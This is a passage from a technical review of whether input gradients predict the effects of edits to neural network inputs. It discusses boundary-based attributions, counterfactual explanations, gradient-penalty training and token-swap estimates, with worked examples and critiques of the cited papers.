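|n − g| ≤ λ|x − x′|.

The proof takes one line because the paper defines n as the gradient of the predicted class's score at x′. With this definition, n is normal to the decision boundary only if the gradient of the score for the class on the other side of the boundary is zero or parallel to n.

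The inequality limits the angle between g and n only if its right-hand side is less than |g|. The sine of the angle is then at most λ|x − x′|/|g|. For the two-input network at (0.1, 0), λ has to be 20, because the gradient changes by 4 at the border x₂ = 0.2, which is 0.2 away. The nearest boundary point is 0.412 away, so the proposition allows a gap of up to 8.2. The actual gap is 4, so the proposition holds, but it does not rule out any angle because 8.2 is greater than the gradient's length of 1.

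### Attributions that start from the boundary

The gradient at the input may not match the boundary normal, so Wang and colleagues propose two methods that first look for the nearest boundary point. A boundary-based saliency map is the gradient of the predicted class's score at that point. Boundary-based integrated gradients is the integrated gradients method with that point as the baseline.

In the two-input network, the boundary point nearest to (0.1, 0) is (0.2, 0.4), so the boundary-based saliency map is (−1, −4). For boundary-based integrated gradients, the first half of the line from (0.2, 0.4) to the input lies in the region with gradient (−1, −4), and the second half lies in the region with gradient (−1, 0). The average gradient along the line is therefore (−1, −2). Multiplying its components by the changes in x₁ and x₂ along the line, −0.1 and −0.4, gives attributions of 0.1 for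 x₁ and 0.8 for x₂, which add up to the whole score of 0.9.

Unlike the plain gradient, both methods rank x₂ as the more important feature for the nearest flip. Raising x₁ alone by 0.1 lowers the score by 0.1, and raising x₂ alone by 0.4 lowers it by 0.8. These drops equal the features' attributions because this network adds the effects of its two features. In networks that combine features in other ways, the drops and attributions may differ.

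When two classes have separate scores, boundary-based integrated gradients, as defined by Wang and colleagues, divides the fall in the predicted class's score among the input features. It leaves out any rise in the other class's score, which also helps to flip the decision. Applying the method to the margin, the difference between the two scores, would include both changes.

### The cost of finding the nearest point

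Finding the exact nearest boundary point is NP-hard for piecewise linear networks, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case. Wang and colleagues ran several adversarial attacks on each image and kept the closest misclassified point.

The measured distances depended heavily on which attacks were used. For a standard ResNet50 trained on CIFAR-10, repeated gradient steps within fixed radii found boundary points at an average distance of 0.412. Adding the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for a misclassified point while penalising distance, reduced the average to 0.120. A third attack did not reduce it further, but this doesn't prove that those points were the nearest. On ImageNet, the search found a misclassified point for only 72.1% of images with a standard ResNet50. For the other images, the software returned the last point of the first attack, which had not crossed the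 boundary.

The search also takes time. *MFABA* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports that boundary-based integrated gradients processed 1.35 CIFAR-10 images per second with a ResNet-50, compared with 24.6 for ordinary integrated gradients on the same hardware.

### The gap in standard and robust networks

Wang and colleagues compared the gradient at each input with the gradient at the boundary point their search found. They used 5,000 CIFAR-10 images and 1,500 ImageNet images that the networks classified correctly. Each gap below is the length of the difference between the two gradients.

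| ResNet50 | Average distance to boundary point | Gap for the gradient | Gap for integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 0.120 | 59.9 | about 31 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained (radius 0.5) | 1.096 | 1.23 | 2.73 |
| ImageNet, standard | 0.548 | 8.48 | 17.07 |
| ImageNet, adversarially trained (radius 3.0) | 2.617 | 0.41 | 0.69 |

They conclude that adversarial training aligns gradients with the boundary normals. But these gaps depend on the vectors' lengths as well as their directions. The vectors (10, 0) and (0, 10) are 14.1 apart, while (0.1, 0) and (0, 0.1) are only 0.141 apart, although both pairs are at right angles. Adversarial training tends to shorten gradients, so it would reduce the gap even if the angles stayed the same.

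The distances in the table give a rough idea of how much of the drop could come from shorter gradients. In the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, the boundary points were about nine times as far away as in the standard one. If the two networks had similar margins, the robust network's average slope on the way to the boundary would be about a ninth of the standard network's. Gradients nine times shorter would reduce the gap ninefold even if their direction did not improve. The measured gap fell 49-fold, which leaves a factor of about five. If the robust network also had smaller margins, as seems likely, the leftover factor would be smaller.

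The average cosine between the gradient and the boundary normal would settle the question, because it ignores length. Other evidence suggests that gradient directions improve. Andriushchenko and Flammarion used a cosine to measure the alignment between nearby gradients, and it was 0.95 before their adversarially trained network collapsed. But they compared the gradient at an image with the gradient at random points around it, not at the nearest boundary point.

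Wang and colleagues also tested whether smoothing reduces the gap, by comparing SmoothGrad at an image with its value at a point near the boundary of the smoothed network. On 500 images, the gap shrank as the noise increased. This test has the same weakness, since averaging gradients that point in different directions also gives a shorter vector.

### Do boundary attributions locate the object better?

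Wang and colleagues tested whether boundary information gives better explanations by comparing attributions with hand-drawn boxes around the objects in ImageNet photographs. The first measure below is the overlap between the box and the pixels with positive attributions, and the second is the share of all positive attribution that falls in the box. Higher values are better for both.

| Method | Overlap, standard network | Share in box, standard network | Overlap, robust network | Share in box, robust network |
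|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Boundary-based saliency map | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.34 | 0.55 | 0.34 | 0.62 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.65 |
| Boundary-based integrated gradients | 0.38 | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.74 |

The boundary-based saliency map did no better than the plain gradient. Moving to the boundary should have helped if the gradient's only fault were that it isn't normal to the nearest boundary. Wang and colleagues infer that a single piece of boundary doesn't capture all the relevant features, so they average along a path.

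On a third measure, the share of attribution inside the box that is positive, boundary-based integrated gradients scored 0.87 on the standard network and the plain gradient scored 0.50. Much of this difference probably comes from how the method is built. An attack finds the boundary point x′ by moving each pixel in the direction that lowers the score. If x′ = x − sg, where g is the gradient, and the gradient is roughly constant, the attribution for feature i is s·g_i², which is never negative, for object and background pixels alike. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of reference point may explain part of the result.

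Zhu and colleagues tested the methods by restoring and deleting pixels in order of their attributions. On a ResNet-50, boundary-based integrated gradients scored 0.29 for insertion, about twice as high as the gradient (0.14) and integrated gradients (0.15). For deletion, where lower is better, it scored 0.049, worse than the gradient (0.039) and integrated gradients (0.030). Two other networks showed the same pattern. Zhu and colleagues were presenting a competing method, but other researchers had developed the three methods compared here.

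None of these tests measures whether a minimal change to the highlighted pixels would change the network's decision. A box shows where the object is, but the network may rely on something outside the box.

### Near boundaries in fifty directions

In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) looked for many nearby points on the decision boundary around each image instead of one. They used an optimiser to search for the shortest change that made the network misclassify the image, then for the shortest such change at right angles to the first, then for the shortest at right angles to both, and so on. They kept all pixel values within the valid range.

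For two ResNet-50 networks and 100 CIFAR-10 test images, the search found fifty such directions around every image. Paiton and colleagues report how accuracy falls with the length of the change in each of the first ten. Dividing by each network's accuracy on unaltered images gives the percentage of the 100 images whose boundary lies within a given distance:

| Distance | Standard, 1st direction | Standard, 10th direction | Adversarially trained, 1st direction | Adversarially trained, 10th direction |
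|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46% | 12% | 5% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 98% | 89% | 12% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 100% | 28% | 4% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 60% | 19% |
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 97% | 81% |

For 89 of the 100 images, the standard network had a decision boundary within 0.25 in the tenth direction. The distance to the boundary grew most over the first few directions, then slowly up to the fiftieth. The changes were still hard to see at the fiftieth direction in the standard network, but became visible at about the twentieth in the adversarially trained network.

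The trained network's decision boundary must bend, because linear margins could not produce this result. With ten classes, at most nine flat boundaries would surround an image, one for each other class. Every direction the search finds would be a combination of the normals to these boundaries, so the search could find at most nine linearly independent directions.

Paiton and colleagues also drew 100 random combinations of the directions for each image and looked for the boundary along each one. The distance to the boundary again grew smoothly as the researchers included more directions, which suggests that the nearby boundary points belong to large connected stretches of boundary rather than isolated spikes. However, the results include only boundary points within the valid pixel range. For the standard network, this could exclude up to 60% of the random combinations, and the missing boundary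 points may be farther away.

### Flatter boundaries after adversarial training

Paiton and colleagues measured the curvature of the decision boundary at points around 50 images, using ten directions for each. They replaced ReLU with a smooth activation function because a ReLU network's boundary is made of flat pieces, and its curvature is undefined at the creases between them. At every point, the boundary bent towards the image in some directions and away from it in others. Curvature was stronger within the near directions that the search had found than within random ones.

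The boundary was flatter in the adversarially trained network. Unlike the gaps that Wang and colleagues report, this result does not have a problem with gradient length. The curvature of a boundary is essentially the second derivative of the margin along the boundary divided by the length of the margin's gradient. Dividing the margin by ten divides both quantities by ten, so the curvature stays the same.

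The gradient at an input may not point to the decision boundary even when the boundary is flat. In the two-input network, each piece of the boundary is flat, but the gradient at (0.1, 0) is 76 degrees off the direction to the nearest piece. For the gradient to point there, it must also keep its direction between the input and the boundary, which depends on the curvature of the score.

The training method affected distance and curvature more than the architecture did. A much larger network, a WideResNet-70, gave similar results, although Paiton and colleagues measured its curvature around only ten images. On MNIST, boundaries were farther away, and for more than 95% of the images the search found fewer than thirty directions. The researchers suggest this is because most MNIST pixels are already close to pure black or white, which leaves little room for valid changes.

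### What one vector leaves out

Even the exact normal at the nearest boundary point is a poor summary when boundaries are close in many directions. Suppose a short step in any of fifty perpendicular directions flips the decision. If the normal points along the first direction, its first-order prediction for a step in any of the other forty-nine is zero change.

A gradient that points partly along all fifty directions does little better. Suppose the boundary is at distance d in each of these directions, and the linear estimate correctly gives the nearest boundary as d, so that |g| = m/d, where m is the margin. The squared components of g along the fifty directions sum to at most |g|², so the squares of the falls in the margin predicted for steps of length d sum to at most m². The root mean square of the predicted falls is therefore at most m/√50, or 14% of m, yet each step removes the whole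 margin. If some of the boundaries are up to twice as far away, the limit rises to at most 28%.

The nearest rival class can differ from one direction to the next, so the margin may also have to change. Within the fifty directions, Paiton and colleagues found a wider mix of rival classes around images in the adversarially trained ResNet-50 than in the standard one, for every class except birds and ships. The gradient of the margin against one rival therefore misses some nearby changes in the predicted class, even in a network that training has given a flatter boundary.

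## Whether the gradient predicts the effect of a deliberate edit

People usually edit an input to learn the effect of a specific change, such as raising an applicant's income, removing a patch of an image or replacing one word with another, rather than to reach the nearest boundary point. For any such edit δ, ∇f(x)·δ estimates the change in the network's output without another run of the network.

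### Counterfactual explanations

In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed explaining an automated decision by describing a change to the input that would have led to a different decision. A bank might tell an applicant that it would have approved her loan if she had earned £4,000 more. Wachter and colleagues discuss using such explanations to understand a decision, contest it and alter future ones. To alter a future decision, the applicant needs a change that works at its full size, and the gradient gives only the rate of change at her current input.

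Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, whose results on gradients appear above, write the search for a counterfactual as

minimise ‖v‖ subject to c(x + v) ≠ c(x),

where c(x) is the predicted class. This is the flip question from the first section. They also give a version in which only one feature may change. In the two-input network at (0.1, 0), the answer to that version is to raise x₂ by just over 0.425.

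The answer depends on how one measures the size of v, even when the score is linear. Suppose the margin is 10 and its gradient is (3, 4). Each row below gives the smallest change, under one measure, that brings the margin to zero, followed by the size of that change under all three measures.

| Measure to minimise | Smallest change | Euclidean length | Total change | Largest change to one feature |
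|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean length | (−1.2, −1.6) | 2.00 | 2.80 | 1.60 |
| Total change | (0, −2.5) | 2.50 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| Largest change to one feature | (−1.43, −1.43) | 2.02 | 2.86 | 1.43 |

An applicant would get three different pieces of advice about the same model. The advice also depends on the units. Making the first feature's unit ten times as large raises its gradient entry from 3 to 30, so the smallest total change now alters only the first feature. And if the applicant can't change the second feature, such as her age, her only option is to lower the first by 3.33 of the original units.

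In the two-input network, the smallest edit that flips the output is (0.1, 0.4) by Euclidean length, (0, 0.425) by total change and (0.34, 0.34) by the largest change to any one feature. All three edits raise x₂ by at least 0.34, although the gradient with respect to x₂ is zero.

### The nearest flip and any flip

Günther and colleagues call an exact solution to the search a strong counterfactual. Every input closer to x than the strong counterfactual must have the same label as x. In the two-input network, the strong counterfactual is (0.2, 0.4), so no change shorter than 0.412 flips the decision.

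Practical software looks for some nearby point with a different label, for example by following the gradient, rather than solving the search exactly. Günther and colleagues call the result a weak counterfactual. The point (3, 0.4) is a weak counterfactual for the two-input network, since its score is −0.3. Reaching it means raising x₁ by 2.9, although a rise of 0.1 would be enough with the same x₂.

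An explanation is informative under this definition if the candidate functions that remain are less able to fit random labels than before. Weak counterfactuals are not informative if the function could be any continuous function, any differentiable function or a decision tree of any depth, because a function from these classes that fits arbitrary labels at a list of random inputs can nearly always be chosen to fit one more label at the counterfactual.

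Weak counterfactuals become informative for simpler functions. A decision tree of depth K has at most 2ᴷ leaves, and fitting the counterfactual can use up one of them. For functions whose slope never exceeds L, the counterfactual is informative only if the user also receives its score. If L is 2 and the score is −0.4, every input within 0.2 of the counterfactual has the same label. Without the score, that distance could be arbitrarily small.

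Strong counterfactuals are informative for all of these classes, including the largest. A random input has a positive chance of falling in the region around x where the label cannot change, and there all remaining candidates agree on its label.

Even a weak counterfactual has one advantage over a gradient, because someone has run the network on the edited input. The search for the edit may have used gradients, but the network's label for the edited input does not depend on their accuracy. The label applies only to that exact edit. If the bank's counterfactual shows approval with an income £4,000 higher, an income £5,000 higher is not guaranteed approval unless the bank also states something about the shape of its model.

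### Tests on trained networks

Bilodeau and colleagues' theorems concern the worst case, so they also tested whether attributions predict finite changes in ordinary trained networks. They used five tabular datasets and three image datasets. The tabular tasks were to classify wine origin, credit approval, chess outcomes and protein location in bacteria, and to predict the age of abalone by regression. For each dataset they trained ten networks from different random seeds and drew twenty test inputs. Average accuracy was 80–100% on the four tabular classification tasks, 99% on MNIST, 90% on Fashion-MNIST and 80% on CIFAR-10.

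For each feature they tested, Bilodeau and colleagues made twenty copies of the input that differed only in that feature. The copies spanned 10% of the feature's range in each direction. The outputs on these copies gave the correct answers to two tasks:

- In the recourse task, the user must say whether raising the feature gives a higher average output than lowering it.
- In the spurious-feature task, the user must say whether the output varies unusually strongly with the feature, which means more than in 80% of comparable cases.

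The user sees only the attribution. For recourse, the user answers "raise" if the attribution is above a threshold. For spurious features, the user answers "sensitive" if the attribution's absolute value is above a threshold. Bilodeau and colleagues tried forty thresholds and plotted the share of true cases caught against the share of other cases wrongly flagged, a plot on which guessing gives a diagonal line.

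SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. On the tabular data, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME (which fits a linear model to outputs around the input) did much better than guessing on some tasks but no better than guessing on many others. On the image data, every method did about as well as guessing.

The results were similar when the copies spanned from 1% to 50% of the range, so overly long steps aren't the only cause of the poor results on images. Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that networks for tabular data can be simple enough for the gradient to predict finite changes. They add that a user cannot know in advance whether a method will work without a lot of other knowledge about the task.

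The image tests provide little evidence about the edits people make to images. Each test moved a single pixel, and Bilodeau and colleagues checked only ten pixels per image. At steps below 1% of the range, rounding sometimes left the output identical for all twenty copies, which suggests that many pixels had almost no effect even at larger steps. The sign of a negligible effect is hard to guess, and a user rarely needs to know it. Painting out an object changes thousands of pixels together and could have a large effect that is easier to predict.

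The comparison is also somewhat unfair to SmoothGrad and LIME. Both applied noise with a variance of 0.1 (a standard deviation of about 0.32) to every feature at once. On images with pixel values from 0 to 1, they therefore described the effects of much larger changes than those in the test, which moved one pixel by at most 0.1.

### Zero gradients at every training point

Some researchers penalise the gradient during training. Suppose a network for chest X-rays has learned to rely on a tag that shows which hospital took the image. A person marks the tag as irrelevant, and training penalises the squared gradient with respect to the marked pixels at every training image. If the gradient predicted the effect of finite edits, the trained network would ignore any change to the tag.

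A simple function shows why it may not. Let

f(x) = x − sin(2πx)/(2π),

with training points at whole numbers. The slope is 1 − cos(2πx), which is zero at every training point, so the penalty is zero. Yet the output rises by 1 between each training point and the next, exactly as it would for f(x) = x.

Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023), in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, found the same behaviour in a small network with two input features, one of them irrelevant. After training with the gradient penalty, the decision boundary ran parallel to the irrelevant feature's axis near every training point, but curved between those points. A strong penalty on the weights straightened the boundary by making the whole network smoother.

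The curvature bound explains why smoothing helps. If the slope is zero at two training points a distance of 1 apart and changes by at most β per unit of distance, the output can change by at most β/4 between them. Guaranteeing a change below 0.1 therefore requires β to be below 0.4. The function above has a β of 2π, far above this limit.

Heo and colleagues state a lower bound for Gaussian process regression, a method that fits a smooth random function to data. Let ρ be the average of 1/ℓ², where the length scale ℓ is the distance over which the function typically varies. With the derivative for the irrelevant second feature fixed at zero at all training points, they claim that

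f(x₁, x₂ + δ) − f(x₁, x₂) ≥ 2δρ · Θ(x₁²x₂⁵(x₂ + δ)),

where Θ hides a constant. They conclude that the fitted function ignores the second feature only if ρ is very small, which means strong smoothing.

No fixed positive constant makes the inequality hold for every dataset. If all the training labels are zero, the fitted function is zero everywhere, so the left-hand side is zero while the right-hand side is positive for positive x₁, x₂ and δ. An example like the one with the sine is enough to show the general conclusion that zero derivatives at the training points don't make a function constant between them.

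### Training on the edits themselves

Heo and colleagues propose training the network on edited inputs instead of penalising the gradient. The training loss then includes the highest loss that any change to the irrelevant features can cause, up to a size of κ per feature. They approximate this highest loss in three ways:

- The simplest method averages the loss over random noise in the irrelevant features.
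- An adversarial search takes several gradient steps towards a more damaging change.
- Interval bound propagation passes a range of values through each layer and obtains a range that is guaranteed to contain the output. In the two-input network, if x₁ is 0.1 and x₂ lies between −0.3 and 0.3, then ReLU(x₂ − 0.2) lies between 0 and 0.1, so the score lies between 0.5 and 0.9.

For the Gaussian process, the change in output is at most 2Cρ · δ_max · f_max, where δ_max is the largest change in the feature and f_max is the largest output. C measures how far an input can be, along the irrelevant feature, from an input with low training loss. Thorough training on edited inputs makes C small, so the limit can be low even without much smoothing.

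Training on edits becomes harder as the number of irrelevant features grows. Heo and colleagues consider a linear model with D irrelevant features that all reveal the label and one relevant feature that measures it with a noise variance of 1/K. Training with random noise gives the relevant feature a weight of K/(K + D). For K = 10, this weight is 0.91 with one irrelevant feature and 0.025 with 392, which is half the pixels of an MNIST image. The noise in so many features cancels out when the model adds them up, so the model can keep using them.

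They tested the methods on four datasets with known irrelevant features. On three of them, they tried every method:

- In Decoy-MNIST, a simple coloured pattern next to each digit reveals the label during training. In the test images, it points to a wrong label.
- In a dataset of healthy and diseased plant leaves, the background helps to predict the label during training. The test replaces every background pixel with an average value.
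- In a dataset of skin lesions, about half the images without cancer contain a coloured patch. The test groups the images by label and by whether the patch is present.

The table gives the accuracy for whichever group of test images the network classified worst.

| Training | Decoy-MNIST | Plants | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.5% | 54.8% | 55.9% |
| Gradient penalty | 46.2% | 68.2% | 60.2% |
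| Random noise | 19.5% | 64.5% | 55.2% |
| Adversarial search | 51.4% | 78.5% | 64.4% |
| Interval bounds | 47.6% | 73.8% | 64.2% |
| Adversarial search and gradient penalty | 95.8% | 76.7% | 67.5% |
| Interval bounds and gradient penalty | 95.0% | 80.1% | 65.2% |

The gradient penalty helped on all three datasets, so small gradients at the training points reduce the effect of finite edits somewhat. The adversarial search and interval bounds did better, especially on the plant images. Combining either with the gradient penalty nearly doubled the worst-group accuracy on Decoy-MNIST.

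Heo and colleagues tested only some of the methods on the fourth dataset, Salient-Imagenet, which consists of photographs with marked irrelevant regions. They added noise to the relevant and irrelevant regions and gave a higher score to networks that depended less on the irrelevant ones. The score was 47.9 with ordinary training, 52.5 with the gradient penalty, 58.7 with the adversarial search and 65.0 with both. The gradient penalty alone lowered accuracy from 96.4% to 88.3%, while the combination lowered it only to 94.6%.

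Heo and colleagues also measured gradients on Decoy-MNIST training images, which gives the most direct evidence on whether the gradient predicts the effect of an edit. For the irrelevant half of the image, the gradient had a median length of 0.0023 in the network trained with the gradient penalty and 6.7 in the one trained with interval bounds. The second was about 2,900 times as long, but the two networks had nearly the same worst-group accuracy when the pattern changed.

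One reason is that the gradient penalty also shrank the gradient for the digit itself. Heo and colleagues divided the gradient length for the irrelevant half by that for the relevant half. The median ratio was 0.26 with the gradient penalty and 0.05 with interval bounds. Accuracy only indirectly measures how far the scores moved, but a near-zero gradient clearly did not mean the network ignored the pattern.

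### Edits that have no small version

Some features cannot change by a small amount. For example, an applicant either has a guarantor or does not. If a network represents this as 0 or 1, the gradient at 0 describes how the output responds to a small increase, such as to 0.001, but that input never occurs.

The training data may not constrain that slope. The functions x and x² agree at both 0 and 1, so a dataset with only those values can't distinguish between them. Their slopes at 0 are 1 and 0 respectively, but changing the input from 0 to 1 raises both outputs by 1. If x₂ in the two-input network took only the values 0 and 1, switching it on at x₁ = 0.1 would lower the score from 0.9 to −2.3, although the gradient predicts no change.

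A feature with several categories usually has one input value for each category, equal to 1 for the current category and 0 for the rest. Changing from category A to category B lowers A's value by 1 and raises B's by 1, so the first-order prediction is the gradient entry for B minus the entry for A. However, both entries are slopes measured at category A.

Deleting part of an image is also a large change, and it requires choosing what replaces the deleted pixels. For replacement values b, the first-order prediction is the sum over the deleted pixels of (bᵢ − xᵢ) times the gradient entry. For a black object, this sum is zero if the replacement is black and may be large if it is white. Heo and colleagues filled the plant backgrounds with an average pixel value to avoid an unintended shift in brightness. Bilodeau and colleagues describe earlier methods that either learn which parts of an image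 to blur or cover random parts and record the output. They note that nobody has proved when these methods are reliable.

### Swapping one word for another

A language model turns each token, a word or part of a word, into a list of numbers called an embedding. Let e be the embedding of the present token, e′ that of a replacement, and g the gradient of the score with respect to e. The first-order estimate of the effect of the swap is

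g · (e′ − e).

Suppose g = (1, −2) and the embeddings of "good", "great" and "bad" are (0.5, 0.1), (0.6, 0.1) and (−0.6, 0.4). The estimated effect is +0.1 for replacing "good" with "great" and −1.7 for replacing it with "bad". The second swap covers about eleven times the distance, so the gradient may change more along the way. The points in between are not word embeddings, so the model need not behave sensibly there.

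This estimate is attractive because one backward pass gives g for every position in a text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a text of twenty tokens has about a million single-token swaps. One can estimate the effects of all of them with dot products, then run the model on the few that look most promising.

Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues argue in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) that first-order estimates miss important effects in language models. Their method scores each earlier token's influence on the model's next token. It adds a Hessian-based measure of curvature to a measure of how much masking the token changes the predicted probabilities. It then multiplies the sum by a weight for how strongly attention carries information from that token to the prediction.

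They also analyse the error of the first-order estimate. Let Δ be the change in the embeddings that restores a set of masked tokens. If the log-probability is smooth enough, the error of an estimate made at the masked input is exactly

½ |ΔᵀHΔ|,

where H is the Hessian at some point between the masked and the full input.

Pramanik and colleagues claim that this error has a lower bound. If every eigenvalue of H is at least μ in absolute value, they write, the error is at least ½μ|Δ|². This is false when the eigenvalues have different signs. Take

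g(x₁, x₂) = ½(x₁² − x₂²),

with the masked input at (0, 0) and the full input at (1, 1). The Hessian has eigenvalues 1 and −1 everywhere, so μ = 1 and the claimed minimum error is 1. But the gradient at (0, 0) is zero, and g is zero at both points, so the first-order estimate is exactly right.

The mistake is in the last step of the proof. With yⱼ as the components of Δ along the eigenvectors, the proof claims that |Σλⱼyⱼ²| is at least the smallest |λⱼ| times Σyⱼ². That holds if all the eigenvalues have the same sign, but otherwise the terms can cancel. Pramanik and colleagues partly acknowledge this when they remark that the error may be small in "sign-cancelling directions". A text of 512 tokens with 4,096 numbers each has a Hessian with about two million eigenvalues, which are unlikely to all have the same sign with none close to zero.

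The Hessian at the input can miss the effect of a finite change, as it does in the two-input network. The paper's own example of a misleading gradient is ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 2) at (0, 0). The gradient and the Hessian are both zero there, but moving x₁ to 2.1 raises the output to 0.1.

The masking term avoids this weakness because it comes from running the model on an edited input. It takes one run for each token masked, so masking every token in a 512-token text takes 512 runs. The combined score is never negative, so it does not show whether an edit would raise or lower the probability of the next token.

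Pramanik and colleagues tested four language models, in part by perturbing the input according to the attribution scores and measuring the shift in the output. With GPT-J on a dataset of long-range word relationships, their method scored 10.3, integrated gradients 1.87 and the best of the other methods 2.05. Part of the lead is probably because their method includes a masking term that measures much the same thing as this test, although they report that removing any component lowered the score. They did not compare their method with the plain gradient.

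Their second measure is the share of attribution on relevant text minus the share on a distracting passage. They define the attributions as non-negative and summing to 1, so the measure cannot exceed 1, but they report values of 4.25 to 5.10 for their method. These values must be on some other scale, which makes them hard to interpret.

### Running the network on the edited input

The most direct way to find the effect of an edit is to make the edit and run the network again. *Marginal Effects for Non-Linear Prediction Functions* (2022) defines the forward marginal effect of a step h as

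f(x + h) − f(x).

The step can change one feature or several. The result is a change in output rather than a rate of change, because it is not divided by the step size. The method also works for models such as random forests, whose derivatives are zero almost everywhere. The actual changes listed for the two-input network in the first section are forward marginal effects.

A forward marginal effect is exact for its own step, but scaling it does not reliably give the effect of a larger or smaller step. In the two-input network, raising x₂ by 0.425 lowers the score by 0.9, while raising it by half as much lowers the score by only 0.05. Löwe, Scholbeck and colleagues (2023) therefore include a measure of non-linearity in *fmeffects*, a software package for computing these effects, to warn users against reading the change as linear.

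The cost depends on how many edits the user wants to compare:

| Edits to compare | Further runs of the network |
|---|---|
| One chosen edit | 1 |
| Deleting each 16 × 16 patch of a 224 × 224 image | 196 |
| Deleting each pair of these patches | 19,110 |
| Changing each of the image's 150,528 values separately | 150,528 |
| Every replacement for one token, from a vocabulary of 50,000 | about 50,000 |

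For a single edit, the gradient has no advantage, since a backward pass takes at least about as much computation as running the network again. In the experiments by Bilodeau and colleagues, twenty runs per feature were enough to get the correct answers that the attributions often missed. The gradient saves a lot of computation only when there are thousands of candidate edits. It can be used to make a shortlist, and running the network on each shortlisted edit then removes false alarms. But an edit whose gradient is zero, such as raising x₂ in the two-input network, never reaches the shortlist.

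A user may also want to rule out an effect over a whole range of values, which requires a limit on the slope. Suppose the slope is at most 1 and the user wants to know whether raising a feature by up to 0.05 can move the output by 0.01 or more. If some rise does, the output must also differ from its original level at every rise less than 0.01 away. At least one of five runs, at rises of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, would therefore show a change. If the slope could be as high as 100, the same guarantee would take 500 runs. The number of runs also grows exponentially with the number of features that can change together.

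Even if we know exactly how the network responds to an edit, the edited input may be one that could never occur. For example, if we change an applicant's age from 50 to 20 but leave her 25 years of employment unchanged, no such applicant could exist. Günther and colleagues give a simple case in which two features are always equal in the data, so every real input lies on the line x₁ = x₂. One can then change the function anywhere off that line without changing any prediction on real data.

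Changing x₁ alone moves the input off the line where the data lie, so the effect depends on how the network behaves on inputs unlike any in the data. The gradient has the same problem, because each of its entries also describes a change to one feature with the others held fixed. Changing both features together would keep the input realistic, but the user would need to know how the features are related. Neither the gradient nor another run of the network can show this.
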